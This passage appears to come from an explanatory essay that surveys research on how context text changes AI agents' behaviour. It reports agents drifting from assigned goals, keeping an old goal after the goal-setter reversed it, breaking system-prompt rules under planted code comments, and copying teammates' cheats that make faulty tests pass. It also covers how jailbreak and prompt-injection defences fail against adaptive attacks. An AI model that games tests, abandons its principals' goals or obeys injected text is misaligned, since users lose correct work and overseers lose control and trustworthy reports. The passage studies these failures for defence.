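θ(w) = θ(w′)

for every pair of untrusted texts. The weights satisfy noninterference, but like a read-only record of the request, they stay the same even when the agent obeys an instruction to buy a gift card.

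Text in the context can change the model's disposition, which is how it would respond to whatever comes next. For two texts w and w′ and a later situation x, M(θ, w followed by x) may differ from M(θ, w′ followed by x) even though the weights θ are the same. The weights determine which dispositions a text can produce, and the text determines which of these the model has. A stranger's text does not change the weights during a conversation, but it can affect them later if a developer trains the model on that conversation.

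### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how well agents keep a goal given in the prompt. An agent managed a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then received news and emails that favoured profit, though none told it directly to change its goal. The drift score compares two runs:

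drift = share of budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. This is a paired test of the action sequence, and the researchers make no claims about the agent's internal state.

All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal sharply reduced drift.

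In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, although it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held. Some of these runs contained no outside pressure, so drift in those runs came from the agent's own history under trusted instructions. A noninterference condition that varies only untrusted text would not cover such drift.

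Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying patterns in their context. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length mostly reduced drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

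Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered.

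An agent can also hold on to a goal for too long. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The agents' history overrode a change made by the party entitled to set the goal.

Training affects which way an agent drifts. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and put comments arguing against it in the code. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run from the ninth of 12 tasks onward. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments argued against it. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, instead drifted away from a privacy rule.

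This asymmetry is indirect evidence of values held in the weights, since the prompts and comments were designed as mirror images. An attacker could also exploit it, because a false security warning may persuade an agent to ignore its user. But such a comment isn't always manipulation. One was a report that outside auditors had found a serious privacy violation, and an agent might believe the report and break the rule because it thinks its user would want it to.

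### A teammate's accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how agents respond to each other's work. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

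Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In some, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked in rounds and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, with any code that passed the tests labeled "accepted".

| What the agent had | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No team | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. But the rise in cheating from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's cheat, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

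The effect of being shown one accepted cheat varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without one and 86% with one, while the rates for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show the agent a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the permission explanation. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, so permission can't fully explain the behavior.

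The two explanations have different implications for the agent's goal, although the behaviour is the same in both cases, as with the agent that buys the more expensive kettle. If the agent merely learned a method, it may have wanted to pass the tests all along. If it inferred permission, it changed its belief about what its instructions allowed, which would violate a specification that protects its understanding of the user's wishes.

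Vaid also looked for internal evidence in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. On a scale where 0 is the model's state when working alone and 1 is its state when told that cheating is allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The new disposition was mostly in the conversation, and it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

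In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, cheating spread from a single planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

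Since the weights determine how a model responds to its context, developers can try to train it to be less affected by that context. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and a jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model behaves well until someone adds a cue to the prompt.

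Let p be a clean prompt, p̃ the same prompt with a cue added, and θ₀ the weights before training. The aim is a paired-run condition:

M(θ, p̃) = M(θ₀, p)

To approach it, Irpan and colleagues sample an answer y from the original model on the clean prompt, then train the model to give that answer when the cue is present. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss for each pair as

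−log Pr[y given p̃, θ].

The loss, averaged over possible answers y, equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides of the condition, so it is lowest when they match. A model that gave every prompt the same empty answer would satisfy noninterference but not this condition, because the right-hand side fixes what the answer should be.

A second method trains the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, to match. For jailbreaks, the researchers selected between 830 and 1,330 training examples in which the model refused the clean request but answered the disguised one. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on other harmful requests and on harmless requests that look harmful.

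| Training method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Match answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Match both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the two sets of harmful requests, matching answers cut successful jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also substantially increased refusals of harmless requests, a problem Irpan and colleagues expect other training data to fix. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and matching answers did not lower scores on a test of general knowledge.

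Consistency training makes a model's existing behaviour more consistent, whether or not that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues used only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the same request without the jailbreak, because otherwise they might have trained it to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites later work in which such training made existing misalignment worse. If a model's weights already held a bad objective, this training could keep text in the context from correcting it.

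The cues in these tests were also in the user's own prompt, so they were trusted input in the kettle example's terms. One could use the same loss with a web page containing an injection as p̃ and the same page without the injection as p. That would train a version of the decision-rule condition, but someone would first have to decide which parts of the page were evidence.

### Why a low average is not a guarantee

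Noninterference has to hold for every untrusted text. Consistency training lowers an average over the pairs that the developer collected, and a low average permits large exceptions. Let D be the divergence between the two sides of the condition for a particular cue, and let q be the share of prompts that contain this cue. Divergences are never negative, so if the average is ε, then

q · D ≤ ε, and therefore D ≤ ε / q.

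Suppose the original model always refuses a request in the same words, and training has brought the average divergence down to 0.001. If a cue cuts the probability of this refusal to 0.1%, the divergence on prompts containing it is ln 1000, or about 6.9. If fewer than 1 in 7,000 prompts contain the cue, it can prevent the refusal 99.9% of the time without pushing the average above 0.001. The average doesn't limit the effect of a cue the developer never collected, because none of the prompts contain it.

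Summary scores can hide a cue's effect on individual answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures sycophancy as the probability of the suggested answer with the cue minus its probability without the cue. If a cue raises this probability on some questions and lowers it on others, the differences could cancel out and give a score of zero even though many answers changed.

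Attackers look for the exceptions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, each adapted to its target, bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Irpan and colleagues tested jailbreaks that were absent from training, but a fixed set of prompts isn't adapted to the defence as an attacker's prompts would be.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found the same weakness in Google DeepMind's own tests. Small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks. They also found that training on attacks made Gemini harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its other abilities. Attacks then take more effort, but Shi and colleagues state that nobody can list every possible attack, and that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models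 in toy settings.
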